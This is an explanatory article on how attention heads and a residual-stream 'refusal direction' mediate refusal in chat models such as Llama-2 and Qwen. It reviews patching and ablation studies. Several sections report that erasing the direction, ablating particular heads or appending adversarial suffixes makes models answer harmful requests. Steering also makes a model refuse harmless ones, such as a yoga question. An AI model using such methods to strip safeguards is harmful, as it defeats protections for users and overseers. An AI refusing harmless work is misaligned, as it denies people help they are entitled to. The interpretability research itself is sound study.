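# Attention heads and refusal in language models: what has been found and what attention patterns can show

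## What does an attention head do, and what counts as refusal?

In a chat model, refusal means declining a request instead of answering it. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud and harassment. A typical refusal is an apology or a sentence that starts "I cannot". Attention heads are small units inside the model that copy information from one position in a text to another. A large model has thousands of them, and they are the only parts of a standard transformer (the design behind most current language models) that move information this way. Whatever a user's words contribute to a refusal must therefore pass through some of these heads to reach the position where the answer begins, so researchers have searched for the heads that refusal depends on.

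The search belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computation inside a trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the work as a cycle in which researchers take the network apart into components, guess what each one does, and test the guess against the model's behaviour, for example by intervening on the component.

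### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

Inside, each token position starts out with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. The model then applies a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP, a feed-forward block, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running sum is the residual stream. In symbols, for position $i$:

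$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The heads take in every position up to $i$, while the MLP takes in position $i$ alone.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there for later components to use unless one of them cancels it. The residual stream vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A single head works in a small part of that space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can write to it without interfering with each other. The paper studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Full chat models share the additive structure, but the paper's complete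 breakdown of the computation in toy models does not carry over to them.

An MLP multiplies the vector at its position by one matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what each detector adds to the residual stream when its pattern appears. A single detector tends to respond to several unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has units for.

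After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the starting embedding. A given head's term in the score of "Sorry" is therefore its direct contribution to that score. A head in an early layer also changes the input to all the later components, and that indirect effect is counted in their terms.

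### One head, worked through

Leaving out some details such as normalisation and position encoding, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O), \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the four $W$ matrices are fixed by training and $d$ is the size of the head's working space.

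The right-hand formula determines how much weight the head gives each position, or where the head "looks." The current position supplies a query, $x_i W_Q$, and each position up to and including the current one supplies a key, $x_j W_K$. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score. Softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this division, softmax would move into a range where training gets almost no signal.

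The left-hand formula gives what the head writes to the residual stream. The output matrix $W_O$ maps each position's value vector into the residual stream's space, and the head adds up the results, each multiplied by its attention weight.

For example, suppose the text has four tokens: a start marker, "make", "poison", and an end tag that closes the user's message. The head is working at the end tag, so it can draw on all four. Suppose the query's scores with the four keys are about 1.1, 0, 1.6 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives about 3, 1, 5 and 1, then divides by the total of 10 to get weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. In a real model each value is a long vector, but here we follow a single direction in the residual stream and record each value as one number that already includes the effect of the output matrix.

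| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| "make" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "poison" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| end tag | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.1 |

The head writes 1.1 along this direction. Almost all of that comes from "poison", and none comes from the start marker, although the start marker has the second-largest weight.

Two different changes to the example would each make the head write 0.1. In the first, the weights stay the same and the value at "poison" drops to 0. In the second, the value at "poison" is back to its original level, but the whole 0.5 of weight on that word moves to the start marker. Only the second change would be visible in a picture of the attention pattern. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes this contrast in terms of legibility, since anyone can plot which tokens a head attends to, but nothing makes the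 vectors it moves correspond to anything a person could name.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify separating a head's two jobs, choosing where to look and moving information from there. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In their attention-only models, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from choosing where to look.

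The example includes an end tag because chat models receive every request in a chat format, which puts fixed markers, called template tokens, around the user's message. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists the formats for five model families. In the Qwen family, an end-of-turn marker follows the message, then a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Llama-2 uses only a short closing tag. Many formats also allow a system prompt, a block of standing instructions before the user's message.

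The template tokens after the user's message carry no information of their own about the particular request, but a head at one of these positions can draw on the whole message. A head can use only its own position and earlier ones, so in the middle of a request it has no access to the words that follow. At the last template token, the model computes its probabilities for the first token of the answer.

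### How models come to refuse, and how to tell that they have

Pretraining, the first phase of training, teaches a model to continue text but does not make it reliably refuse harmful requests. Refusal comes from post-training, in which developers shape the model into an assistant using broadly two approaches. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In preference optimisation, the model learns from comparisons between answers, and refusals are preferred for harmful requests. Both approaches target the model's outputs without specifying which heads, MLPs or directions should produce a refusal, so researchers have to look for them.

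Language models refuse more than harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled eleven sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some requests break a safety or content policy. Others ask for something the model cannot do, treat it as though it had a body, or are too incomplete to answer. Still others are harmless but sound dangerous, and refusing them is a mistake known as over-refusal. Most work on refusal heads concerns requests that break a policy, and its findings may not hold when a model declines because a question makes no sense.

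To say that a head matters for refusal, a researcher needs a numerical measure of refusal. The one that takes the least compute doesn't require the model to generate an answer. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family begins its refusals with a few stock phrases, so they added up the probabilities of those phrases' first tokens at the end of the prompt to get $P$, and used the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. At zero, the model is as likely to start with a refusal token as not. A similar measure is the difference between the scores of one refusing token, such as "I", and one complying token, such as "Sure". This version is convenient for studying heads because the difference is still a sum over the model's components, so researchers can read off each head's direct contribution.

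The first token doesn't always show whether the full answer is a refusal. For Llama-3, Arditi and colleagues counted only one token as refusing, the "I" of "I cannot", but "I'm happy to help" starts with the same token. A head can also have a large effect on the log-odds without changing any answer. If it raises $P$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds rise from about 2.2 to 4.6, but a model that always outputs its most likely token could start with the same word in both cases.

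Matching stock phrases is at least based on text the model has produced. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve phrases, including "I apologize" and "As an AI", and counted an answer as a refusal if any of them occurred anywhere in it. This catches formulaic refusals quickly and at any scale, but it can miss other refusals and count compliant answers as refusals. One model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round. No phrase matched, so the answer counted as compliance. Another model's answer counted as a refusal because it began by saying that it could not assist with illegal activities, although it then outlined how one might break into a secure facility.

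The remaining option is a judge that reads the whole answer. Human readers are the natural standard, but they are slow and do not always agree, so most studies use a second language model, and some check a sample of its verdicts against people's. The share of harmful requests that the judge finds answered is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Judges handle both of the cases above correctly, but what they can miss depends on the question they are given. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it passed as safe a bomb-making "tutorial" that was harmless nonsense. That verdict is right about danger but misleading about refusal, because the model that wrote the tutorial had plainly not refused. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different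 judge for harmful requests and phrase matching for harmless ones, while Joad and colleagues asked their judge whether the answer was a refusal. Rates from these studies are therefore not interchangeable. Judges also assess only what the experimenter generates, commonly one answer per request, cut off after a fixed length.

The term "refusal head" means only that manipulating the head changes a stated measure of refusal. The same head may qualify when refusal is measured by first-token scores but not when a judge reads the answers.

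### The refusal direction

In 2023, Arditi and Obeso looked for refusal heads in a single model, Llama-2 7B Chat. In a 2024 paper, they and their colleagues asked instead whether refusal corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, regardless of which components write to it. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each layer and each template token after the message, the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each difference is a candidate direction pointing from "harmless" towards "harmful". They kept the candidate that had the strongest effect on refusal in separate validation prompts while disturbing little else.

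They then tested the chosen direction by erasing it and by adding it. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction, so that the residual stream had no component along it, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. After erasure, scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, which suggests that the intervention had not simply damaged the models. However, accuracy consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

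Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof, which seems accurate. They chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so its success on new prompts shows that such a direction exists, but not that the difference between two averages will always find it. They also didn't claim to know what the direction means. It might stand for harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence. The effect of erasing the direction could also depend on the system prompt. On 159 requests from the HarmBench test set, the harmful compliance rate of Llama-2 7B after erasure was 79.9% without a system prompt but 22.6% with the default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines, so something in the model evidently still responded to those instructions. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference, even when the researchers used Llama-2's.

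Projecting a head's output onto the direction gives a single number, like the 1.1 in the four-token example, that measures how strongly the head writes along it. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the direction when the request was harmful. These heads normally attend mainly to the request. The researchers then appended an adversarial suffix, a string (usually gibberish to a human reader) that gets the model to comply. The heads' attention moved from the request to the suffix, and their output along the direction fell far more than with a random suffix of the same length. This result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one suffix, and the experiment did not shift the attention alone to test whether the output would fall.

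Researchers still compute the refusal direction in much the same way. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one for Qwen3-8B and another for Llama-3.1-8B. But other findings challenge the idea that there is a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions, and cones of directions, that control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work that separates the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for their eleven kinds of request, yet adding any of them raised refusal in nearly the same way. When they erased the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

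## How do researchers test whether a head matters for refusal?

Researchers can change a head's output and see whether the model still refuses. They can also leave the model unchanged and calculate how much the head's output pushes it towards refusing. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every head in a large model, but only changing the head's output can show that refusal depends on the head.

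### Swapping a head's output between two requests

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation in one run of the model (here, the output of one head) with its activation from another run. Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, used this method to search for refusal heads in Llama-2 7B Chat. All their requests had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 harmful endings, such as "gun", and 16 harmless ones, such as "pie". For one pair of requests and one head, the test goes like this:

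1. Run the model on the harmful request and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the harmless request and record a refusal score. Arditi and Obeso took the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" at the last position.
3. Run the harmless request again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Every later component now works from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the new refusal score with the one from step 2, then move on to the next head.

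Suppose the refusal score is 6 for the harmful request, −4 for the harmless one, and −3 for the harmless one with the patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such a result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{harmless}}{\text{harmful} - \text{harmless}} = \frac{-3-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = 0.1$$

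So this head's output closes a tenth of the gap.

A patching result always depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation identifies those that process the language. With guns and pies in the same sentence frame, heads that process English grammar or the form of a request mostly don't show up, because their output is nearly the same in both runs. But a head that only distinguishes weapons from food would still show up, even if it had nothing to do with harm.

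A small change to the prompts can alter which heads the test finds. Zhang and Nanda worked with GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the test found all three when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause.

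### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching from the harmful run into the harmless one tests sufficiency, meaning whether the head's harmful-run output is enough to induce refusal when everything else about the request is harmless. Patching in the opposite direction tests necessity. The researcher runs the harmful request, gives the head the output it had on the harmless one, and checks whether refusal weakens. If $R$ is the refusal score, then

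$$\text{sufficiency} = R(\text{harmless, head from harmful}) - R(\text{harmless})$$
$$\text{necessity} = R(\text{harmful}) - R(\text{harmful, head from harmless})$$

Papers often call the two directions "denoising" and "noising", which is confusing here because the names depend on whether the harmful or the harmless prompt counts as clean. The definitions above don't depend on that choice.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why a head can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two heads can cause refusal alone, patching either one into a harmless run will induce refusal, but replacing either one in a harmful run will have no effect because the other still causes refusal. If refusal needs both heads, replacing either one in a harmful run will weaken refusal, but patching just one into a harmless run will have no effect.

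Arditi and Obeso's result resembles the either-head case. Patching a small set of heads made the model refuse harmless requests. But the model still strongly refused a harmful request when they ablated those heads or replaced their outputs with ones from a harmless request. In a comment on their post, they concluded that the heads appeared to be sufficient but not necessary for refusal, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

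A head can pass the sufficiency test without recognising harm. Its saved output comes from a run in which every earlier layer has processed the harmful request, so a head near the end of the model may just be relaying what earlier components computed. Path patching, a variant in which the researcher lets the substituted output reach only one chosen later component, can separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

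### Calculating a head's contribution

Direct logit attribution calculates a head's own term in the output scores. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, so a head's direct contribution to refusal is

$$\text{head}_h \cdot (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}})$$

where the two $u$ vectors belong to a refusing token and an answering one. This needs one run per prompt and yields a number for every head. There is a complication, which is that models rescale the residual stream before the final step, and the scale depends on all the components together. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, handles this by measuring the scale in the full run and holding it fixed while calculating each head's share.

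Direct attribution measures only what a head writes straight to the output. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 1,152 heads, Frank found a head in layer 17 that ranked only 292nd by direct attribution over 120 pairs of prompts. Of the ten heads he then tested by patching in both directions, this one had the strongest combined effect. Its influence runs largely through later heads, so its direct attribution is small.

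Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did in Qwen 1.8B, avoids part of this problem. The projection is the dot product of the output with a unit vector along that direction. A head can score highly by writing a signal that later components use, even if it has little direct effect on the output scores. But the projection only describes what the head writes. Another head may cancel that signal, or several others may write the same one, in which case refusal would survive without this head.

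Researchers can turn the projection into an intervention by patching only the part of a head's output that lies along the direction, but the result can mislead them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this effect an interpretability illusion, and a two-number example shows how it arises. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later component uses it. Suppose the second is 0 for every request, but later components would respond if it changed. The activation is then (1, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 0) for a harmless one. Patching from the harmful activation into the harmless one along the diagonal direction gives (0.5, 0.5). The output may change because the second number has moved, although that number never moves when the model runs normally. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the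 output unchanged, so running both versions is useful.

### Ways to ablate a head

Ablation means neutralising a head's output and seeing what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that it mainly tests whether the head is necessary. The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the output with.

In the earlier four-token example, the head writes 1.1 along the chosen direction. Suppose the matched harmless request replaces "poison" with "soup", the attention weights stay the same, and "soup" has a value of 0. The head then writes only the 0.1 that comes from the end tag.

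| What the researcher does | What the head writes |
|---|---|
| Leaves the head alone | 1.1 |
| Sets the output to zero | 0 |
| Uses the output from the "soup" request | 0.1 |
| Uses the average output over both requests | 0.6 |
| Makes the attention uniform | 0.75 |

Setting a head's output to zero, called zero ablation, can mislead because, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model. For example, a head might write 5 along some direction for every request. That constant would carry no information about harm, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it could disrupt them in ways unrelated to refusal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models (which score answers during training), includes a warning that zero ablation by construction puts a model in a state outside its normal range.

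Replacing the head's output with an average keeps whatever the head writes on every prompt and removes what varies between prompts. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. The 0.6 in the table is the average for one harmful request and one harmless one. An average over harmless requests alone might be about 0.1, while an average over harmful ones could be so close to 1.1 that the ablation would do almost nothing.

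Researchers can replace a head's output with its output from another prompt, which is the necessity test described above. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to zeroing or averaging the output because the replacement is usually closer to something the model would really produce, and because the researcher can choose a prompt that differs only in harmfulness.

Researchers can also replace the head's attention pattern with uniform attention, which gives every visible position the same weight, here 0.25. The values don't change, so "poison" still contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the end tag contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Most of the head's output still comes from "poison", but the head no longer gives some positions more weight than others. If refusal weakens, that selective weighting probably mattered. The head may still matter even if refusal holds, because it continues to move information.

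The head's output under uniform attention also depends on the length of the prompt. With 96 more tokens that each have a value of 0, the output would be 3/100, or 0.03, instead of 0.75. Uniform attention can even increase a head's output. If the head had given 0.97 of its weight to the start marker and 0.01 to each of the other three tokens in the original prompt, it would have written 0.03, and uniform attention would have raised that to 0.75. These effects matter when interpreting the Ships score, an early measure for finding safety heads that relies on this kind of change to attention.

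Researchers can also ablate only part of a head's influence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one head in GPT-2 Small with its average, separately along the direct path to the output scores and along the paths through later components. Most of the head's effect on the quality of the model's predictions came through the direct path, so direct attribution would have been a fair guide for that head. They also caution that ablation scores can mislead when other components make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

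### Why refusal is harder to study than a one-word task

The John and Mary task has one right token and one plausible wrong one, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, in 32 layers of 32. Patching each head separately in both directions for 16 pairs of requests takes 32,768 runs, even if each run is scored only once, at the end of the prompt. But refusal is a property of the whole answer, so measuring it properly means generating an answer in each run, perhaps hundreds of tokens long, and having a judge read it. Testing every pair of heads together would mean 523,776 combinations for each request.

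Researchers screen heads with a method that takes little compute and run the more demanding tests on only a few. Frank calculated direct attributions for all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, narrowed the set by intervening along a single direction, and then patched ten. This is reasonable, but if the screening misses a head that matters, researchers won't run the stronger test on it.

The choice of score can also cause researchers to miss heads. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring the probability of the correct name failed to detect a head in GPT-2 Small that works against that name. In the run with altered names, the probability averaged only 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall. The same could happen when measuring the probability of "Sorry" after a harmless request. A difference between two scores has no such lower limit, which is one reason they recommend it.

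Frank uses a measure that covers more than one token without generating a new answer each time. He takes the start of the model's answer to the harmless prompt and calculates how improbable those same words are under the model after the sensitive prompt. The gap is the difference in improbability between the two prompts, and patching a head closes part of it. For the layer-17 head in Qwen3-8B, tested on politically sensitive questions, necessity was 1.13% of the gap and sufficiency was 0.34%. "Sufficient" here means that the head's output has a measurable effect in the expected direction, which is a much weaker claim than that it makes the model refuse. The measure may also pick up a change of subject, since a pie recipe is an unlikely reply to a question about guns whether or not the model would refuse.

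### What a sound test needs

The requests should differ only in harmfulness and should be the same length where possible. Arditi and Obeso padded their shorter prompts so that the last token of each object fell at the same position. Including harmless requests with alarming words, such as one about a glue gun, would also help catch heads that respond to "gun" in any sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow differences between prompts to search for components and a much wider range to confirm them. The confirming prompts should be new, because a head selected for its large effect on one set of prompts will tend to look better on that set than elsewhere.

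Researchers ablate random heads from the same or nearby layers to see how much disturbance any ablation causes. In an exploratory check on 20 pairs of prompts, Frank zeroed the layer-17 head and measured how much later heads' contributions to refusal fell. The average drop was 10.51%, compared with 3.91% for ten random heads at similar depths. The largest drop among those ten was 7.66%, so the chosen head had a larger effect than any of them, but by less than the 10.51% alone would suggest.

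A researcher who tests many heads will also find some large effects by luck. To check for this, Frank randomly flipped the signs of his measurements 10,000 times and recorded the largest combined effect among the ten heads each time. None was as large as the real effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the effect is small.

Patching needs its own control, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inserting unrelated activations for comparison. If a head's output from a second harmless request raises the refusal score as much as its output from a harmful one, the disturbance itself is causing the increase. Damage to the model can also look like a real effect when the refusal score is the difference between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure". A model that normally favours "Sorry" by a wide margin will favour it by less if a patch scrambles all its scores, even though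 it is no closer to giving an answer. Looking at the two scores separately helps to expose this, as does checking the model on ordinary requests.

Finally, people need to read the model's answers, because machine labels can be wrong. When Frank had people check a sample of machine-labelled answers and corrected for the errors they found, the estimated refusal rate for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 57.9% to 69.7%. In a separate experiment on the same model, he intervened on the head that had shown the strongest combined necessity and sufficiency of those tested. Human readers judged that the model refused 32 of 33 harmful requests after the intervention, compared with 33 of 33 before.

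## Which heads did the first searches find?

Between 2023 and 2025, four studies searched chat models for the attention heads responsible for refusal, each with a different method. All four examined Llama-2 7B Chat, so their results can be compared. Meta released that model in July 2023, and the newest model that any of the four searched for refusal heads, Qwen2-7B, dates from June 2024. Later models may distribute refusal across heads differently.

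### Six heads that induce refusal

Arditi and Obeso posted their patching experiment with guns and pies, *Refusal mechanisms*, in December 2023. Before patching single heads, they patched the whole residual stream from a harmful request into a harmless one, one layer and one token position at a time. They expected strong effects in early layers at the object's position, where the patch effectively turns "pie" into "bomb" for the rest of the model, and in late layers at the last position, where it replaces the output directly.

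They also found a strong, unexpected effect in layers 5 to 15, at the opening bracket of the tag that closes the user's message. That bracket is the same in every request, so earlier layers must have moved information about the object there. When they patched the stream at the bracket in layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, and its refusal still mentioned pies. The model apparently represents whether a request is harmful separately from what it is about at that position.

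The researchers next looked for the components that write this signal. Most of it came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads passed their threshold. Patching all six produced only a partial refusal. The model said it was happy to help with the pie, warned that it could not supply a recipe with illegal ingredients, and then suggested some classic pies. When the researchers doubled the six patched outputs, the model refused outright. It then also refused to explain how to make a fishing rod, a quilt, a poem or a teddy bear, and it treated the teddy bear as if it were alive.

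The claim that these heads are sufficient for refusal needs qualification. The clearest refusals came when the heads' outputs were twice as large as on harmful requests. Arditi and Obeso also showed individual answers instead of reporting a refusal rate, and their requests all had the same wording apart from the object. However, they informally repeated the analysis with other prompt formats, and four heads turned up in all of them.

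The six heads were not necessary for refusal, since the model kept refusing harmful requests without them. But the researchers could weaken refusal by using the heads' outputs. For each head, they subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The six differences pointed in similar directions, so they averaged them. Adding this average to the residual stream at the bracket made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model start to comply with a harmful request.

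These results are consistent if other components also write along the same direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever the total along that direction is above 2, the six heads write 3, and everything else writes 4. Silencing the heads leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 6 from the full total of 7 leaves 1, so it stops refusing. The subtraction also cancels most of what the other components write, so its success doesn't show that the model needs the six heads.

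An informal blog post, *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, repeated the search in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using only objects that are one token long. It again found a signal just after the object, this time at the full stop, in layers 8 to 15. Eleven heads passed the same threshold. Adding those heads' contributions did not induce refusal in the 2B model, and it worked in the 9B model only after the author scaled them up by a factor of more than 26. Steering with a difference vector worked in both models. This is one person's small experiment, but it suggests that the signal is easier to reproduce in other models than the small set of heads is.

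By then, the original researchers had also stopped focusing on heads. They later explained that patching had given them a rough outline of a refusal circuit but little insight into how refusal works, so they looked for a feature shared by many different harmful requests. This change made sense given the failed necessity tests, because erasing a shared signal removes it no matter which components write it. Arditi and colleagues later found a direction for such a feature in 13 models. They also suggested that the circuit had been hard to find because fine-tuning may mostly adjust existing machinery, in which case there might be no dedicated refusal circuit.

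### Scoring heads by ablation

Head-level searches continued all the same. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated heads in Llama-2 7B Chat and in Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on the same pretrained Llama-2. They ranked the heads with what they call the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the score is

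$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{-h}\big) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{-h}(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that the answer starts with token $t$, and $p_{-h}(t)$ is the same probability with the head ablated. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the ablation changes nothing.

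Ships measures how much the model's first-token probabilities change, but not whether the change makes the model more likely to answer. Suppose a model starts with "I", as in "I cannot", with probability 0.9, and with "Sorry" or "Sure" with probability 0.05 each. Ablating one head swaps the probabilities of "I" and "Sure", and ablating another swaps those of "I" and "Sorry". Both heads score about 2.46, although the model would comply in the first case and only apologise in the second. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's refusals are so similar that any change from them probably makes it more likely to answer. This is an assumption, but they also tested the top-scoring heads by ablating them and generating answers.

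Ships has the advantage of using little compute. Zhou and colleagues report that it scores heads in about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that generate a full answer for each ablation.

The researchers mainly ablated a head by making its attention uniform. For each harmful request, they did this to the head with the highest Ships score and generated up to 128 tokens. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 for Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 for Vicuna.

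The large rise in Llama-2 depends on several choices in the experiment. The top-scoring head could differ from one request to the next, so the result doesn't come from a single fixed head. The researchers also used a plain format that labeled the query and the answer but left out the markers used in Llama-2's chat training. With Llama-2's official format and a short system prompt, the intact model complied with none of the requests, and the ablation raised the compliance rate to a little over 0.3. That is still a large effect for one head, but only about half the rise seen with the plain format.

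Zhou and colleagues also judged answers by matching phrases. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of about forty expressions, including "However" and "responsible", and they counted very short or repetitive answers as harmless. This method would count a harmful answer containing "However" as a refusal, and it might count a fluent answer on another subject as compliance. The second error could be more common after an ablation, because a disrupted model is more likely to go off topic.

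### From single requests to whole sets

To find heads that matter across many requests, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after each ablation. They stacked the final-layer activations for all the harmful requests into a matrix, with one row per request, and used singular value decomposition to extract its strongest patterns. They repeated this with a head ablated and added up the angles between the two sets of patterns:

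$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \phi_k, \qquad \cos\phi_k = \sigma_k\big(U^{\top} U_{-h}\big)$$

Here $U$ and $U_{-h}$ hold the $r$ strongest patterns (left singular vectors) before and after the ablation, and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. The principal angles $\phi_k$ measure how far apart two subspaces are.

For example, two requests might have activations that lie along one direction, with sizes 3 and 4. Scaled to length one, the pattern is (0.6, 0.8). If ablating a head changes the sizes to 4 and 3, the pattern becomes (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between the two patterns is 0.96, so the angle is about 16 degrees. But if the ablation halves both sizes, the pattern is still (0.6, 0.8) and the head scores zero. So a head could get a low score even if removing it weakened the same signal by the same proportion in every harmful request, which is roughly how one might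 expect a general refusal head to behave.

An algorithm called Sahara extends the score to groups of heads. It picks the highest-scoring head, then scores every pair that includes that head and keeps the best one. It keeps adding heads this way until it has a small group, usually of no more than five. To find a group of three in Llama-2, it scores 3,069 combinations instead of about 178 million. This search can miss heads that compensate for each other, because ablating either one alone changes little.

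Zhou and colleagues compared uniform attention with a second form of ablation, scaling a head's output down to almost nothing. The table gives the average change in the harmful compliance rate for groups of one to five heads.

| Model and ablation | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, uniform attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Llama-2, output scaled down | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna, uniform attention | +0.11 | +0.33 |
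| Vicuna, output scaled down | +0.13 | +0.08 |

In Llama-2, uniform attention had the largest effect when applied to groups of three heads. As the groups grew beyond three, the model produced more nonsense, which counted as harmless.

The researchers also ablated each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads separately and measured the model's compliance with harmful requests. Ablating most heads made almost no difference. Head 26 in layer 2 had the largest effect, and the same few heads had the largest effects on both sets of requests. These results are better evidence than the Ships ranking alone because they come from answers the model generated.

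### Are these "safety heads"?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that certain heads extract the features that make a request recognisable as harmful, and that making their attention uniform prevents this. The consistency across datasets gives this conclusion some support, as does the overlap between the top heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna, although the two models share a pretrained base and would probably have many heads in common anyway.

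The results for scaled-down outputs are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. If refusal depended on information that a head extracts, reducing the head's output to almost nothing should remove that information at least as thoroughly as making its attention uniform. Yet in Llama-2, scaling down the output had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the model makes up for the loss. It may, but the same redundancy should also make up for the loss when attention is uniform.

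A simpler explanation is that uniform attention makes a head produce output it normally wouldn't. In the earlier four-token example, uniform attention increased the output of a head that had given nearly all its weight to the start marker. If the same happens in layer 2, about thirty later layers process the extra output, and refusal might fail because of that output rather than because the model has lost anything. Comparing the size of the head's output with and without uniform attention would help to test this.

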